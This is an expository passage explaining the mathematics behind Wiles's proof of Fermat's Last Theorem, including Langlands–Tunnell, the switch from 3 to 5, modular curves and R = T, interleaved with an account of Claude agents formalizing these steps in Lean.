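Up to scalars, a finite group of 2×2 complex matrices is cyclic, dihedral (the symmetries of a regular polygon, including the non-cyclic four-element group as a degenerate case), A₄, S₄ or A₅. Irreducibility excludes the cyclic groups, and solvability excludes A₅. Erich Hecke dealt with the dihedral case in the 1920s. Langlands proved the A₄ case and part of the S₄ case in *Base Change for GL(2)* (1980), and Tunnell completed the S₄ case in 1981.

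For a semistable curve with irreducible mod 3 representation, only S₄ can occur. Suppose 3 did not divide the number of permutations. Then the numbers of permutations and matrices would both be powers of 2. By Tate's description of a node, ramification at a prime ℓ ≠ 3 acts through matrices of order 1 or 3. Order 3 would be impossible here, so the representation would ramify only at 3. Since Q(√−3) is the only quadratic field that ramifies only at 3, the group of matrices would have only one subgroup of index 2, and a group of 2-power order with this property is cyclic. All the matrices would then commute with that of complex conjugation and preserve its two eigenlines, contradicting irreducibility. So 3 divides the number of permutations. Some of the permutations are odd, because the determinant takes the value −1, and irreducibility means that no line is fixed by all of them. The only subgroup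 of S₄ with these three properties is S₄ itself.

### From weight 1 to weight 2

Elliptic curves correspond to eigenforms of weight 2, so g has the wrong weight. The remedy is to multiply it by another form of weight 1, the Eisenstein series

E = 1 + 6(q + q³ + q⁴ + 2q⁷ + …).

The coefficient of qⁿ inside the brackets is the sum of ε(d) over the divisors d of n. E has level 3 and the same factor ε as g. The weights of g and E add up to 2 and their factors ε cancel, so the product gE is a cusp form of weight 2 on Γ₀(N) (enlarging N to a multiple of 3 if necessary). Every coefficient of E after the first is a multiple of 6, so gE and g have the same coefficients modulo 3.

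The Hecke operators also agree modulo 3. In weight 1, the coefficient of qⁿ in T_ℓ g is b_(ℓn) + ε(ℓ)b_(n/ℓ). In weight 2, the second term has ℓ in place of ε(ℓ), but ℓ and ε(ℓ) are congruent modulo 3. Therefore T_ℓ multiplies gE by b_ℓ modulo 3.

Usually gE is only an eigenform modulo 3. In the example, b₂ = −√−2 and b₄ = b₂² − ε(2) = −1. The coefficients of q² and q⁴ in gE are then 6 − √−2 and 5 + 6b₃. If gE were an eigenform, the second coefficient plus 2 would equal the square of the first, so

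7 + 6b₃ = 34 − 12√−2.

This would make b₃ equal to 9/2 − 2√−2, which is impossible because b₃ is an algebraic integer. The two sides do agree modulo 3.

A lemma of Pierre Deligne and Jean-Pierre Serre supplies a true eigenform. It applies to commuting operators on a finite-dimensional space that has a basis in which their matrices are integral. If the operators have a common eigenvector modulo a prime, then they also have a true common eigenvector whose eigenvalues reduce to the same values, possibly after the ring of numbers is enlarged. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has the eigenvector (0, 1) modulo 3, with eigenvalue 0. It has no eigenvector over the integers, but after √3 is adjoined it has eigenvectors with eigenvalues √3 and −√3, which both reduce to 0 modulo √3.

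For a single operator, the lemma follows from factoring the characteristic polynomial, because a root modulo 3 must be the reduction of some true root. For several operators, the proof uses the ring they generate over the 3-adic integers. The eigenvalues modulo 3 define a map from this ring to a finite field. Because the ring has a finite basis over the 3-adic integers, this map lifts to one with values in a finite extension of them. The lifted map gives the eigenvalues of a true eigenvector.

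Applying the lemma to gE gives an eigenform of weight 2 whose coefficients match the curve's traces modulo a prime above 3. The lemma controls only the eigenform's eigenvalues, so the eigenform need not be close to gE. But the definition of a modular representation requires only that the eigenvalues match, so the curve's mod 3 representation is modular.

### The published proof: climbing through fields

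Langlands and Tunnell work with automorphic representations. The adeles of a number field combine all its completions, which for the rationals are the real numbers and the ℓ-adic numbers for each prime ℓ. Cusp forms are now functions on the group of invertible 2×2 matrices over the adeles, and this group acts on the space of cusp forms. A cuspidal automorphic representation is an irreducible piece of this space. Over the rationals, each eigenform generates one such representation, and the aim is to find the one that matches ρ.

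A Galois representation ρ of a number field F is easy to restrict to an extension K, because the Galois group of K is a subgroup of that of F. Base change is the corresponding operation on automorphic representations. Suppose the matrix of Frobenius at a prime of F has eigenvalues u and v. If the prime splits completely in K, Frobenius at each prime above it has the same eigenvalues. If it remains prime in K and K has degree d over F, the eigenvalues become u^d and v^d.

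Langlands proved that base change exists when K is a cyclic extension of F of prime degree. He also proved that a cuspidal representation over K comes from F exactly when the Galois group of K over F leaves it unchanged. With this second result, one can start over a large field, where ρ is easier to handle, and work down to the rationals.

For the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve with discriminant Δ, the fields are explicit. Over K = Q(√−3), only the even permutations of the lines remain. Adjoining a cube root of Δ to K gives a field L, over which only the identity and the swaps of two pairs remain. The curve y² + y = x³ − x² has discriminant −11, so L is K with a cube root of 11 adjoined. The only nonzero cubes modulo 7 are 1 and −1, and 11 leaves remainder 4, so Frob₇ must cycle three lines, which explains the entry for 7 in the table.

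The descent from L then goes as follows.

1. Over L, the representation is dihedral. It comes from a character of a quadratic extension, and class field theory and Hecke's construction give a matching automorphic representation.

2. This representation is unchanged by the Galois group of L over K, so it comes from K. There are three candidates over K, which differ by characters of order 3, and the determinant of ρ singles out one. To show that it matches ρ at every prime, Langlands compares three-dimensional representations built from the two sides.

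3. The result over K comes from the rationals, but now there are two candidates. They differ by the factor ε, so their coefficients have opposite signs at primes that leave remainder 2 modulo 3. The determinant cannot separate them, because ε² = 1.

In the third step, Tunnell chooses between the two candidates using the cubic field generated by the real cube root of Δ. Over this field, the remaining permutations form a dihedral group with 8 elements, so ρ again has a matching automorphic representation. Langlands's theorem does not cover this field because it is not a Galois extension of the rationals, but Hervé Jacquet, Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro and Joseph Shalika had just proved base change for such cubic fields. Exactly one of the two candidates agrees with ρ after this base change.

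We must still check that this candidate is correct at all but finitely many primes ℓ. If ℓ leaves remainder 1 modulo 3, it splits in K, where the match is already known. If ℓ leaves remainder 2, every number has exactly one cube root modulo ℓ, so some prime of the cubic field above ℓ has the same Frobenius as ℓ. The match over the cubic field then gives the match at ℓ.

The proof of base change uses a trace formula. The simplest trace formula is for a circle of length 1. Averaging a function on the circle over translations, weighted by a smooth function f on the line that vanishes outside a bounded interval, multiplies each wave e^(2πikx) by a Fourier coefficient of f. The trace of this operator is the sum of those coefficients. It is also the sum of f(n) over all integers n, and the equality of the two sums is Poisson's summation formula. For GL₂, one side becomes a sum over automorphic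 representations, with extra terms from forms that are not cuspidal, and the other becomes a sum over conjugacy classes of matrices. Langlands matched the conjugacy classes for F with "twisted" classes for K, and deduced a match between the representations.

### Claude's harmonic analysis

Little of this was feasible in Lean when Imperial College London drew up its plan for the modern proof. According to the plan, even defining automorphic forms in Lean was a big challenge, and there was little point in formalizing statements such as cyclic base change until automorphic representations had been defined. Buzzard later listed harmonic analysis, in a comment to Anthropic, among the fields that Claude had formalized.

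On Day 5, according to Anthropic's timeline, Claude was working on a statement that a certain space of functions has finite dimension. The functions live on a region D of finite volume, and an operator R(f) averages them over translations:

R(f)φ(x) = ∫ f(g) φ(xg) dg.

Here f is a fixed smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded set. Let V be the space of cusp forms φ in the class under study that satisfy R(f)φ = φ. The condition is natural because, similarly, a holomorphic function's value at the centre of a disc is its average over the disc.

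Claude had first argued that R(f) is compact, meaning that it sends every bounded sequence of functions to one with a convergent subsequence. The functions fixed by a compact operator always form a finite-dimensional space. Claude then noticed that an argument of Roger Godement gives the dimension bound directly. It needs only a constant C such that every φ in V satisfies

|φ(x)| ≤ C‖φ‖ for all x in D,

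where ‖φ‖² is the integral of |φ|² over D.

To derive the bound, choose functions φ₁, …, φ_m in V that are orthonormal on D. Fix a point x, and let S(x) = |φ₁(x)|² + … + |φ_m(x)|². Combine the functions into one, using the complex conjugates of their values at x as coefficients:

φ = φ̄₁(x)φ₁ + … + φ̄_m(x)φ_m.

At x this function has the value S(x), and since the φᵢ are orthonormal, ‖φ‖² = S(x). The inequality becomes S(x) ≤ C√S(x), so S(x) ≤ C². Now integrate over D. Each |φᵢ|² has integral 1, so the left side gives m, and

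m ≤ C² · vol(D).

No orthonormal set in V can be larger than this, so dim V ≤ C² · vol(D).

The bound can be exact, for example on the circle. Let V be the span of e^(2πikx) for k = −1, 0 and 1. These three functions are orthonormal and S(x) = 3 everywhere, so the smallest possible C² is 3. The circle has length 1, and the bound is also 3, the dimension of V.

Proving the inequality for C is harder when D has a cusp. In the upper half-plane, a cusp looks like a strip of width 1 that extends upwards forever. The area element is dx dy/y², so the part of the strip above height 1 has finite area, equal to 1. But a disc of fixed hyperbolic radius at height y is roughly y units wide, so it wraps around the strip about y times. A crude estimate of R(f)φ therefore grows with y. Cusp forms avoid this growth because their average over each horizontal turn is zero, so the contributions from the turns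 nearly cancel.

Claude did not need compactness for the dimension bound, but kept the statement for use in proving the discrete decomposition of the cuspidal space. This theorem says that the space of square-integrable cusp forms with a given central character (which fixes how scalar matrices act) is a direct sum of irreducible representations. Some function spaces do not decompose this way. Every square-integrable function on the circle is a sum of waves e^(2πikx), but on the whole line the waves are not square-integrable, and a function is an integral over a continuous range of frequencies. Forms that are not cuspidal also produce such a continuous range.

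The space of cusp forms decomposes into irreducible subspaces because the operators R(f) are compact on it. Given a nonzero closed invariant subspace, choose f so that R(f) is self-adjoint and nonzero there. By compactness, R(f) has a nonzero eigenvalue λ on this subspace, with a finite-dimensional eigenspace. Among the closed invariant subspaces of it that contain λ-eigenvectors, choose one whose λ-eigenspace has the smallest dimension. Take a λ-eigenvector v in it, and let U be the closed subspace spanned by the translates of v. If U split into two orthogonal invariant parts, its λ-eigenspace would split too. By minimality, one part would contain the whole λ-eigenspace, including v, and would therefore be all of U. So U is irreducible. Repeating the argument on the orthogonal complement decomposes the whole space.

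### New vectors at ramified primes

Recovering an eigenform with a definite level from an automorphic representation requires choosing a suitable vector in the representation. The representation is a product of local pieces, one for each prime and one for the real numbers. At an unramified prime ℓ, the local piece contains a nonzero vector, unique up to scaling, that every invertible matrix of ℓ-adic integers fixes. At a ramified prime there is no such vector.

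The substitute is a new vector, also called an essential vector. Its definition uses the invertible ℓ-adic integer matrices whose lower-left entry is divisible by ℓ^c, for a given exponent c. We look for a nonzero vector that each of these matrices multiplies by the value of the central character at the matrix's lower-right entry δ, just as ε(δ) appears in the equation for g. William Casselman proved that such vectors exist once c is large enough, and that at the smallest possible c there is only one, up to scaling. This smallest c is the exponent of ℓ in the level.

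For the curve of conductor 11, ramification at 11 acts through a matrix of order 3. The matrix's complex lift has trace −1, so its eigenvalues are the two nontrivial cube roots of 1. The lift therefore fixes no nonzero vector, and because 11 does not divide the matrix's order, the exponent c is the full dimension, 2. The level of the weight-1 form is therefore divisible by 11², although the curve's conductor is only 11.

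At noon on Day 10, one agent handed the step on new vectors to another with an estimate of "weeks". The second agent's 7,300-line proof was accepted on its first submission at 2:16 pm. In an update that Anthropic quotes, Claude attributed the speed mostly to a proof it had written on Friday, two days earlier, which already contained the hard representation theory "in disguise".

### The theorem in Lean

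The last statement left to prove was one that Claude called the cuspidal case. The platform accepted its proof at 11:05 am on Day 11, which also completed the proofs of the main Langlands–Tunnell statement and a second statement that Claude labelled the "switch row".

Anthropic describes the result as the case the proof needs, namely that if the Frey curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible, it comes from a modular form. The definition `ModularRepOfLevel` cannot be used to state this, because it works modulo the exponent of a Frey package, which is at least 5. The Lean proof therefore needs a separate formulation at the prime 3.

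The classical theorem also covers A₄ and dihedral images that never arise from a semistable curve's mod 3 representation. Stated for automorphic representations, it applies over any number field and does not require ρ to be odd. Claude classed its "Langlands–Tunnell" as a restricted version, and the project's documentation warned against citing it as a formalization of the general theorem.

Anthropic's timeline does not explain how Claude handled base change or Tunnell's choice between the two candidates. The compact operators, the discrete decomposition and the new vectors would fit the published argument, but they are standard tools that another proof could also use. Buzzard wrote in his Xena post that, as he understood it, the formalization faithfully follows the early literature, but he was describing the proof as a whole and did not discuss base change.

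The difference matters for reuse because Buzzard's project needs cyclic base change for totally definite quaternion algebras, which are relatives of the ring of 2×2 matrices, and a description of which representations arise from it. A theorem about the mod 3 representation of a Frey curve would not provide either. Such a theorem is not enough alone even for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the Frey curve's mod 3 representation may be reducible, in which case Wiles has to start from the prime 5.

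## The switch from 3 to 5

The Langlands–Tunnell theorem gives Wiles a starting point only when the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve is irreducible. Some semistable curves fail this condition, and a curve can fail it even if it has the shape of a Frey curve. The triple −5 + 32 = 27, for example, satisfies the congruences that the Frey construction needs: −5 leaves remainder 3 modulo 4, and 32 divides the second number. Its curve,

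y² = x(x + 5)(x + 32),

is semistable and has conductor 30. Substituting y = 7x + 8 turns the equation into (x − 4)³ = 0, so (4, 36) is a rational point of order 3. The mod 3 representation preserves the line that this point generates.

Let E be a semistable elliptic curve whose mod 3 representation is reducible. Wiles deals with such curves by bringing in a second elliptic curve. He remarks that this is the only place in his paper where he really deforms the elliptic curve and not just its Galois representation. Rubin and Silverberg give the argument in detail in *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures*.

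1. The mod 5 representation of E is irreducible. Otherwise E would give a rational point of a kind that X₀(15) does not have.
2. The elliptic curves with the same mod 5 representation as E form a family with one rational parameter. Choose a semistable curve E′ in this family whose mod 3 representation is irreducible.
3. By Langlands–Tunnell and modularity lifting at 3, E′ is modular.
4. The eigenform of E′ has coefficients equal to the traces of E′, which are congruent to those of E modulo 5. The mod 5 representation of E is therefore modular.
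5. By modularity lifting at 5, E is modular.

### The rational points of X₀(15)

If the mod 3 and mod 5 representations of E both preserve a line, the two lines generate a cyclic subgroup of order 15 that every Galois symmetry preserves. E and this subgroup then define a rational point on X₀(15) that is not a cusp. X₀(15) has genus 1, and Rubin and Silverberg give its equation as

y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16).

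Frey's construction produces this curve from 3² + 4² = 5². It has eight rational points: infinity, (0, 0), (−9, 0), (16, 0), (−4, ±20) and (36, ±180).

There are no other torsion points, because distinct torsion points stay distinct modulo 7, where the curve has exactly eight points. To rule out points of infinite order, one can use the curve's L-function, a complex function built from its traces. By a theorem of Victor Kolyvagin, a modular elliptic curve has only finitely many rational points if its L-function is nonzero at 1. X₀(15) is modular, and LMFDB gives the value of its L-function at 1 as about 0.350. A descent in Fermat's style also rules them out.

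Four of the eight points are cusps, one for each divisor of 15. The other four come from one curve with a subgroup of order 15, together with its quotients by the subgroups of order 3, 5 and 15. According to the *Extended Example* in the documentation for the computer algebra system Magma, these four points give one class of curves up to isogeny and twisting, with j-invariant −25/2.

No curve in this class is semistable. The j-invariant is c₄³/Δ. If a curve has good reduction at 5, then 5 does not divide its minimal discriminant, so the exponent of 5 in j is a multiple of 3. If it has a node at 5, the exponent is negative. The exponent of 5 in −25/2 is 2, so every curve with this j-invariant has a cusp at 5, and so does every curve isogenous to one of them. One example is y² + xy + y = x³ − x − 2, which has c₄ = 25 and Δ = −2 · 5⁴. A semistable curve therefore cannot have reducible representations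 at both 3 and 5.

Rubin and Silverberg finish this step differently. They note that the four points correspond to curves already known to be modular, through an eigenform of level 50. Their version also covers curves that are not semistable.

X₀(15) plays the same role in later work over larger number fields. Thorne's *Elliptic curves over Q_∞ are modular* (2015) shows that a non-modular elliptic curve over certain fields would give a point on X₀(15) or on one related curve. Thorne then proves modularity over the tower of fields in the title by showing that neither curve gains any points there.

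### A shortcut for the Frey curve

The Frey curve has more structure than a general semistable curve, because all four of its points with 2P = 0 are rational. Dividing by one point of order 2 gives a curve with a cyclic subgroup of order 4 that Galois symmetries preserve. If the mod 5 representation were reducible, this curve would also have such a subgroup of order 5, and the two subgroups together would give a rational point on X₀(20) that is not a cusp.

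X₀(20) has the equation y² = x³ + x² + 4x + 4. Its only rational points are infinity, (−1, 0), (0, ±2) and (4, ±10). All six are cusps, so the Frey curve's mod 5 representation is irreducible whether or not its mod 3 representation is, and there are no exceptional curves to examine. For example, the curve of conductor 30 has 12 points modulo 7, so Frob₇ has trace −4. Its characteristic polynomial modulo 5 is X² − X + 2, which has no root.

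The shortcut saves little, since it replaces one genus-1 curve with another. The proof still needs E′, because the mod 5 representation being irreducible does not make it modular, and there is no Langlands–Tunnell theorem at 5. Claude's version of Mazur's theorem could not replace the calculation, because Mazur's two-cusp argument does not work at 5.

### Why genus 0 matters

The second step needs a supply of elliptic curves with the same mod 5 representation as E. For each such curve E′, there is a bijection φ from the 5-torsion points of E to those of E′ that respects addition and the Galois action. The pairs (E′, φ) correspond to the rational points, other than cusps, of a curve X, a twist of the modular curve X(5). Over the complex numbers, each component of X is isomorphic to X(5), but the rational points of X depend on E.

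The genus of X(5) follows from the same formula as the genus of X₀(11). X(5) covers a sphere with 60 sheets, which meet in threes above one point, in pairs above another and in fives above the cusp. So

2g − 2 = 60 · (−2) + 20 · 2 + 30 · 1 + 12 · 4 = −2,

and g = 0. The numbers 20, 30 and 12 are the faces, edges and vertices of an icosahedron.

A curve of genus 0 may have no rational points, as with the circle x² + y² = 3, but if it has one, it has infinitely many, and a single parameter describes them all. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for instance, each line of rational slope t through (−1, 0) meets the circle at one further rational point. X always has a rational point, given by E itself with φ the identity. The component of X through this point therefore has a parameter t, and each rational value of t, apart from any cusps, gives an elliptic curve E_t with the same 5-torsion as E.

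Among odd primes, only 3 and 5 give genus 0. *Local points on twists of X(p) with applications* (2025) uses this fact for both primes. For p = 7, the cover has 168 sheets and genus 3. By Faltings's theorem, a curve of genus at least 2 has only finitely many rational points, so a suitable second elliptic curve might not exist for a switch from 3 to 7.

Rubin and Silverberg write out a family of this kind for the prime 3, where the polynomials are still small. It starts from y² = x³ − x² − 3x − 1 and consists of the curves y² = x³ − x² + a₄(t)x + a₆(t), where

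a₄(t) = −2430t⁴ − 1512t³ − 396t² − 56t − 3

and a₆(t) is a similar polynomial of degree 6. All of them have the same mod 3 representation. At t = 1 the curve is y² = x³ − x² − 4397x + 80629. It has nine points modulo 5, while the original curve has six, so the traces are −3 and 0, which agree modulo 3. For the prime 5 the corresponding polynomials have degrees 20 and 30.

### Choosing the second curve

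A random member of the family usually has an irreducible mod 3 representation, but the proof needs one that certainly does. The four lines in the 3-torsion of E_t correspond to the roots of a polynomial f(t, x) of degree 4 in x. A rational root corresponds to a line that every Galois symmetry preserves, which would make the representation reducible, so t must be chosen so that f(t, x) has no rational roots.

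The polynomial f does not factor when t is a variable. By Hilbert's irreducibility theorem, such a polynomial remains irreducible for infinitely many rational values of t. For example, the simpler polynomial x² − t factors only when t is a square. Applying the theorem to f gives a value t₁ for which E_(t₁) has an irreducible mod 3 representation.

The second curve, E′, must also be semistable. At every prime q other than 5, this follows from E′ having the same 5-torsion as E. Since E is semistable, ramification at q acts on this 5-torsion through matrices of order 1 or 5. If E′ had a cusp at q, some ramification matrix would have order 2 or 3, so E′ has no cusp there.

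This argument fails at 5, so Rubin and Silverberg choose t to be 5-adically close to the parameter of E, meaning that the difference is divisible by a high power of 5. The equations of E_t and E are then so similar that E_t is also semistable at 5. To keep the mod 3 representation irreducible, they pick a prime ℓ ≠ 5 modulo which f(t₁, x) has no root, and make t ℓ-adically close to t₁. Then f(t, x) has no root modulo ℓ either, and therefore no rational root. Because the two conditions concern different primes, infinitely many rational numbers t satisfy both.

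Faltings's theorem would work in place of Hilbert's, but Hilbert's is much easier to prove. The curve f(t, x) = 0 covers the t-line with four sheets, and three of them meet above each of the 12 cusps. This gives 2g − 2 = 4 · (−2) + 12 · 2 = 16, so the genus is 9 and, by Faltings's theorem, only finitely many members of the family have a reducible mod 3 representation.

For a particular curve, one can skip both theorems and test candidates. The mod 3 representation of E₄₄ is reducible, and one candidate is the curve of conductor 132 from the background section, which has the same mod 5 representation. For this second curve, Frob₁₃ has trace 6 and determinant 13, so its characteristic polynomial modulo 3 is X² + 1. This has no root, so the mod 3 representation is irreducible. For both curves, the characteristic polynomial of Frob₁₇ modulo 5 is X² − X + 2, which also has no root, so their shared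 mod 5 representation is irreducible. Both curves have a cusp at 2, so they are not semistable and Wiles's theorem for semistable curves does not apply to them, but the congruences between their traces are the ones the switch uses.

### Back to the original curve

Once E′ is modular, the coefficients of its eigenform f equal the traces of E′, but they agree with the traces of E only modulo 5. In the last example, the eigenform of the second curve has coefficient 6 at 13, while the trace of E₄₄ at 13 is −4. Modularity lifting at 5 then produces another eigenform, whose coefficients equal the traces of E.

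The lifting theorem requires slightly more than irreducibility. The mod 3 representation must remain irreducible when restricted to the symmetries that fix √−3, and the mod 5 representation must remain irreducible when restricted to those that fix √5. Anthropic therefore describes the switch as necessary when the mod 3 representation is "not irreducible enough". Wiles notes that for a semistable curve, ordinary irreducibility implies the stronger condition at 3.

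The same is true at 5. Suppose the representation were irreducible but became reducible over Q(√5). Then there would be two lines, perhaps over a larger field, that every symmetry moving √5 swaps. The square of a matrix that swaps two lines is a multiple of the identity. But for a semistable curve, ramification at 5 gives a symmetry that moves √5 and whose matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, or g and g⁵, where g generates the nonzero elements of the field with 25 elements. The square of this matrix is not a multiple of the identity in either case. For general elliptic curves, an irreducible representation can become reducible over Q(√5), and Magma's documentation lists this among the special cases that need separate treatment in the full modularity theorem.

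### The switch in Lean

Claude had proved the switch by Day 2 of the August run, but it did not prove Langlands–Tunnell and modularity lifting until Day 11. The switch cannot show that any curve is modular without them. This order was possible because the agents worked in parallel on a "unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs", as described by DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me.

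Prove2Me counted the switch as proved at this early date, while the cards for Langlands–Tunnell and lifting were still open, so its proof cannot have relied on them. The Lean theorem must therefore either conclude only that E′ exists or take the missing theorems as hypotheses. Rubin and Silverberg took the second approach in their report, with a proposition that assumes modularity lifting at 3 and 5 and deduces that E is modular. The report went to press in December 1993, just after Wiles had announced that a calculation in his proof of lifting was incomplete, but the gap did not affect their proposition because it assumed lifting.

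Anthropic describes the modularity proof as Wiles's argument for semistable curves "in the form the argument needs", and Asher found that it uses lifting at 3 or 5. The original curve in the switch could be restricted to the Frey curve, but the second curve, E′, could not. Only finitely many curves in the family have all their 2-torsion rational, because they correspond to rational points on a curve of genus 13, so a typical E′ does not have the shape of a Frey curve. Any Lean proof that follows Wiles here therefore needs Langlands–Tunnell and lifting at 3 for a wider class of curves. Judging by its name, the "switch row" that closed together with Langlands–Tunnell on Day 11 may be the version for E′.

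Anthropic does not say in its timeline whether Claude used X₀(15) or the Frey curve's 2-torsion to rule out a reducible mod 5 representation. Either argument would be enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but only the one with X₀(15) would also work in a Lean proof that all semistable curves are modular.

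## Deformation rings and Hecke algebras: what R = T says

For a semistable elliptic curve E and p = 3 or 5, Langlands–Tunnell and the 3–5 switch provide an eigenform whose coefficients are congruent to the Frobenius traces of E modulo a prime above p. Modularity lifting then gives an eigenform, usually a different one, whose coefficients equal these traces. From here on, p is the prime used for lifting and n is the prime exponent in Fermat's equation.

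The proof uses the p-adic representation of E to get from congruence to equality. The Galois group acts on the Tate module of E, which has rank 2, so each element of the group gives a 2×2 matrix of p-adic integers. Reducing these matrices modulo p gives back the mod p representation ρ̄. At a prime ℓ ≠ p of good reduction, the matrix of Frob_ℓ has trace exactly a_ℓ, so E is modular if its p-adic representation comes from an eigenform.

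The lifting theorem states that it does if E is semistable and ρ̄ is irreducible and modular. DDT places this within a much wider conjecture of Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur, which predicts that every odd, irreducible p-adic representation is modular if it ramifies at only finitely many primes and behaves well enough at p.

Wiles studies the p-adic representation of E together with all the other permitted lifts of ρ̄. He encodes the permitted lifts in a ring R and the modular ones in a ring T, and proves that R = T. *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) derives the lifting theorem directly from this equality.

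### A deformation ring for characters

Characters give an example of how a ring can parametrize lifts. The trivial character modulo 3 sends every Galois symmetry to 1. Its lifts to the 3-adic integers are the characters whose values are all 1 modulo 3. In this example, we allow ramification only at 7.

By the Kronecker–Weber theorem, the value of such a lift at Frob_ℓ depends only on ℓ modulo powers of 7. The lift's values also force it to factor through a quotient of order 3, in which ℓ and −ℓ count as the same remainder modulo 7. The remainder 2 generates this quotient. A lift is therefore determined by its value 1 + x at Frob₂, and the only condition on x is (1 + x)³ = 1. The ring of lifts is

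R = Z₃[X]/((1 + X)³ − 1),

where Z₃ is the ring of 3-adic integers. There is one universal character with values in R. It sends Frob₂ to 1 + X, Frob₃ to (1 + X)² because 3 = 7 − 4, and Frob₁₃ to 1 because 13 = 14 − 1. Substituting a number for X gives an individual lift.

The equation for X factors as X(X² + 3X + 3) = 0. Its only 3-adic solution is X = 0, which gives the trivial character. If we adjoin a cube root of unity ω, there are two more solutions, ω − 1 and ω² − 1, which give the two characters of order 3 modulo 7.

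The ring R depends on where we allow ramification. If we allow it at 5 instead of 7, the nonzero remainders mod 5 form a group of order 4, which has no quotient of order 3, so R is just Z₃. If we allow it at 3 instead, R is the power series ring Z₃X. Then X can take any value that is a multiple of 3 in Z₃, so there are uncountably many lifts.

For ramification at 7, the analogue of a Hecke operator sends a function f(x) on the quotient of order 3 to f(ℓx). The common eigenfunctions are Dirichlet characters. Multiplication by 2 cycles the three elements, so the cube of the operator for ℓ = 2 is the identity, and this operator generates the ring T = Z₃[X]/((1 + X)³ − 1). Here R = T means that every permitted Galois character is a Dirichlet character, which is a case of the Kronecker–Weber theorem.

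### The universal ring R

A lift of ρ̄ to a ring A is a representation by 2×2 matrices over A that reduces to ρ̄. Here A can be any complete Noetherian local ring whose residue field is the field with p elements, such as the ring Z_p of p-adic integers. Two lifts to A are the same deformation if a change of basis that reduces to the identity turns one into the other. The determinant of a lift at Frob_ℓ must be ℓ, as it is for an elliptic curve.

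Mazur proved that there is a universal deformation, with coefficients in a ring R. Every permitted deformation to A comes from exactly one map R → A. DDT sketch a proof suggested by Gerd Faltings:

1. All the permitted lifts factor through a quotient of the Galois group with finitely many topological generators, so finitely many matrices determine a lift.
2. Since ρ̄ is irreducible and odd, only scalar matrices commute with all of its matrices. This makes it possible to choose exactly one lift from each deformation, by imposing linear conditions on the entries.
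3. The entries that remain free become variables X₁, …, X_s. The relations in the group and the conditions on ramification become equations between them, and R is the power series ring Z_pX₁, …, X_s divided by these equations.

Some of the variables may be redundant. To find how many are needed, one counts lifts to the ring of expressions a + bε, where a and b are integers modulo p and ε² = 0. Such a lift has the form

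g ↦ (1 + εc(g)) ρ̄(g),

where each c(g) is a matrix of trace zero, because the determinant is fixed. The functions c that satisfy the required conditions, taken up to change of basis, form a finite-dimensional space called a Selmer group. Its dimension is the smallest number of variables that can generate R. In the character example with ramification at 7, X = aε always satisfies (1 + aε)³ = 1 modulo 3, so the dimension is 1 and one variable is needed.

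### The Hecke algebra T

The curves

y² + xy + y = x³ and y² + xy = x³ + x² − 19x + 685

are semistable, with conductors 26 and 78. They have the same mod 5 representation, which is irreducible, and their traces agree modulo 5:

| Prime ℓ | Trace for conductor 26 | Trace for conductor 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | −4 |
| 17 | −3 | 2 |

In general, once we fix the permitted ramification, only finitely many eigenforms have ρ̄ as their mod p representation. For each prime ℓ outside a finite set, we list the coefficients of q^ℓ in these eigenforms. The ring T consists of everything we can build from these lists and the p-adic integers by adding, multiplying and taking p-adic limits. T is a localized Hecke algebra. The full Hecke algebra acts on all eigenforms of a given level, and localizing discards those whose mod p representation is not ρ̄.

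In the example, suppose that we permit ramification at 3 as well as at 2, 5 and 13, with the conditions described below. Then the eigenforms of the two curves are the only ones that qualify. T contains the pairs (−1, 4), (6, −4) and (−3, 2), and it consists of all pairs of 5-adic integers that are congruent modulo 5. With X = (0, 5),

T = Z₅[X]/(X² − 5X).

Without ramification at 3, only the first eigenform remains and T = Z₅.

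Each eigenform has a p-adic representation. Because ρ̄ is irreducible and all the traces lie in T, one can combine these representations into a single one with matrix entries in T. This is a lift of ρ̄, so the universal property of R gives a map R → T. The map sends the trace of the universal deformation at Frob_ℓ to the Hecke operator T_ℓ. Since these operators generate T, the map is surjective.

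### Why an isomorphism makes every lift modular

A permitted lift of ρ̄ to Z_p corresponds to a map R → Z_p. If R = T, this is also a map T → Z_p, and it sends T_ℓ to the trace of the lift at Frob_ℓ. Any such map picks out the entries for one eigenform, so the lift's traces are that eigenform's coefficients. Taking the lift to be the p-adic representation of E proves that E is modular.

In the example, a map from Z₅[X]/(X² − 5X) to Z₅ must send X to 0 or 5, and these two maps correspond to the two curves. If R were larger, say Z₅[X]/(X(X − 5)(X − 10)), the map R → T could still be surjective, but there would be a third lift, at X = 10, with no eigenform.

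### The condition at p and Fontaine's theory

The ring T is always finitely generated as a module over Z_p, so R can equal T only if the conditions on lifts are strict enough. In the character example, allowing arbitrary ramification at 3 gave a power series ring, which is too large. But a two-dimensional lift cannot be unramified at p, because its determinant is ramified there. If E has good reduction at p, the right condition is that the lift is finite flat, meaning that for every k, its reduction modulo p^k comes from a finite flat group scheme over Z_p. The points of E killed by p^k form such a group scheme.

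It is hard to tell from a set of matrices whether they come from group schemes. Fontaine's theory translates the question into linear algebra. In a version due to Fontaine and Guy Laffaille, which DDT use, a finite flat group scheme of p-power order over Z_p, with p odd, corresponds to

- a finite Z_p-module D with a submodule D⁰, and
- linear maps φ: D → D and φ⁰: D⁰ → D such that φ = pφ⁰ on D⁰ and the two images together span D.

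These data determine the group scheme and the Galois action on its points. For example, if D has p elements, then D⁰ is either 0 or D. If D⁰ = 0, φ must be invertible. If D⁰ = D, then φ = pφ⁰ = 0 and φ⁰ must be invertible. Up to unramified twists, these two cases give the group of integers modulo p, with trivial Galois action, and the group of p-th roots of 1.

The theory also makes it easy to count the parameters of flat lifts. For a two-dimensional representation like that of an elliptic curve, D has rank 2 and D⁰ has rank 1. Together φ and φ⁰ give an invertible 2×2 matrix, which has four entries. A change of basis that preserves D⁰ has three free entries, but scalar changes have no effect, so changing basis removes only two of the four parameters. Fixing the determinant removes another, so if only scalars commute with the representation at p, its flat lifts depend on one parameter.

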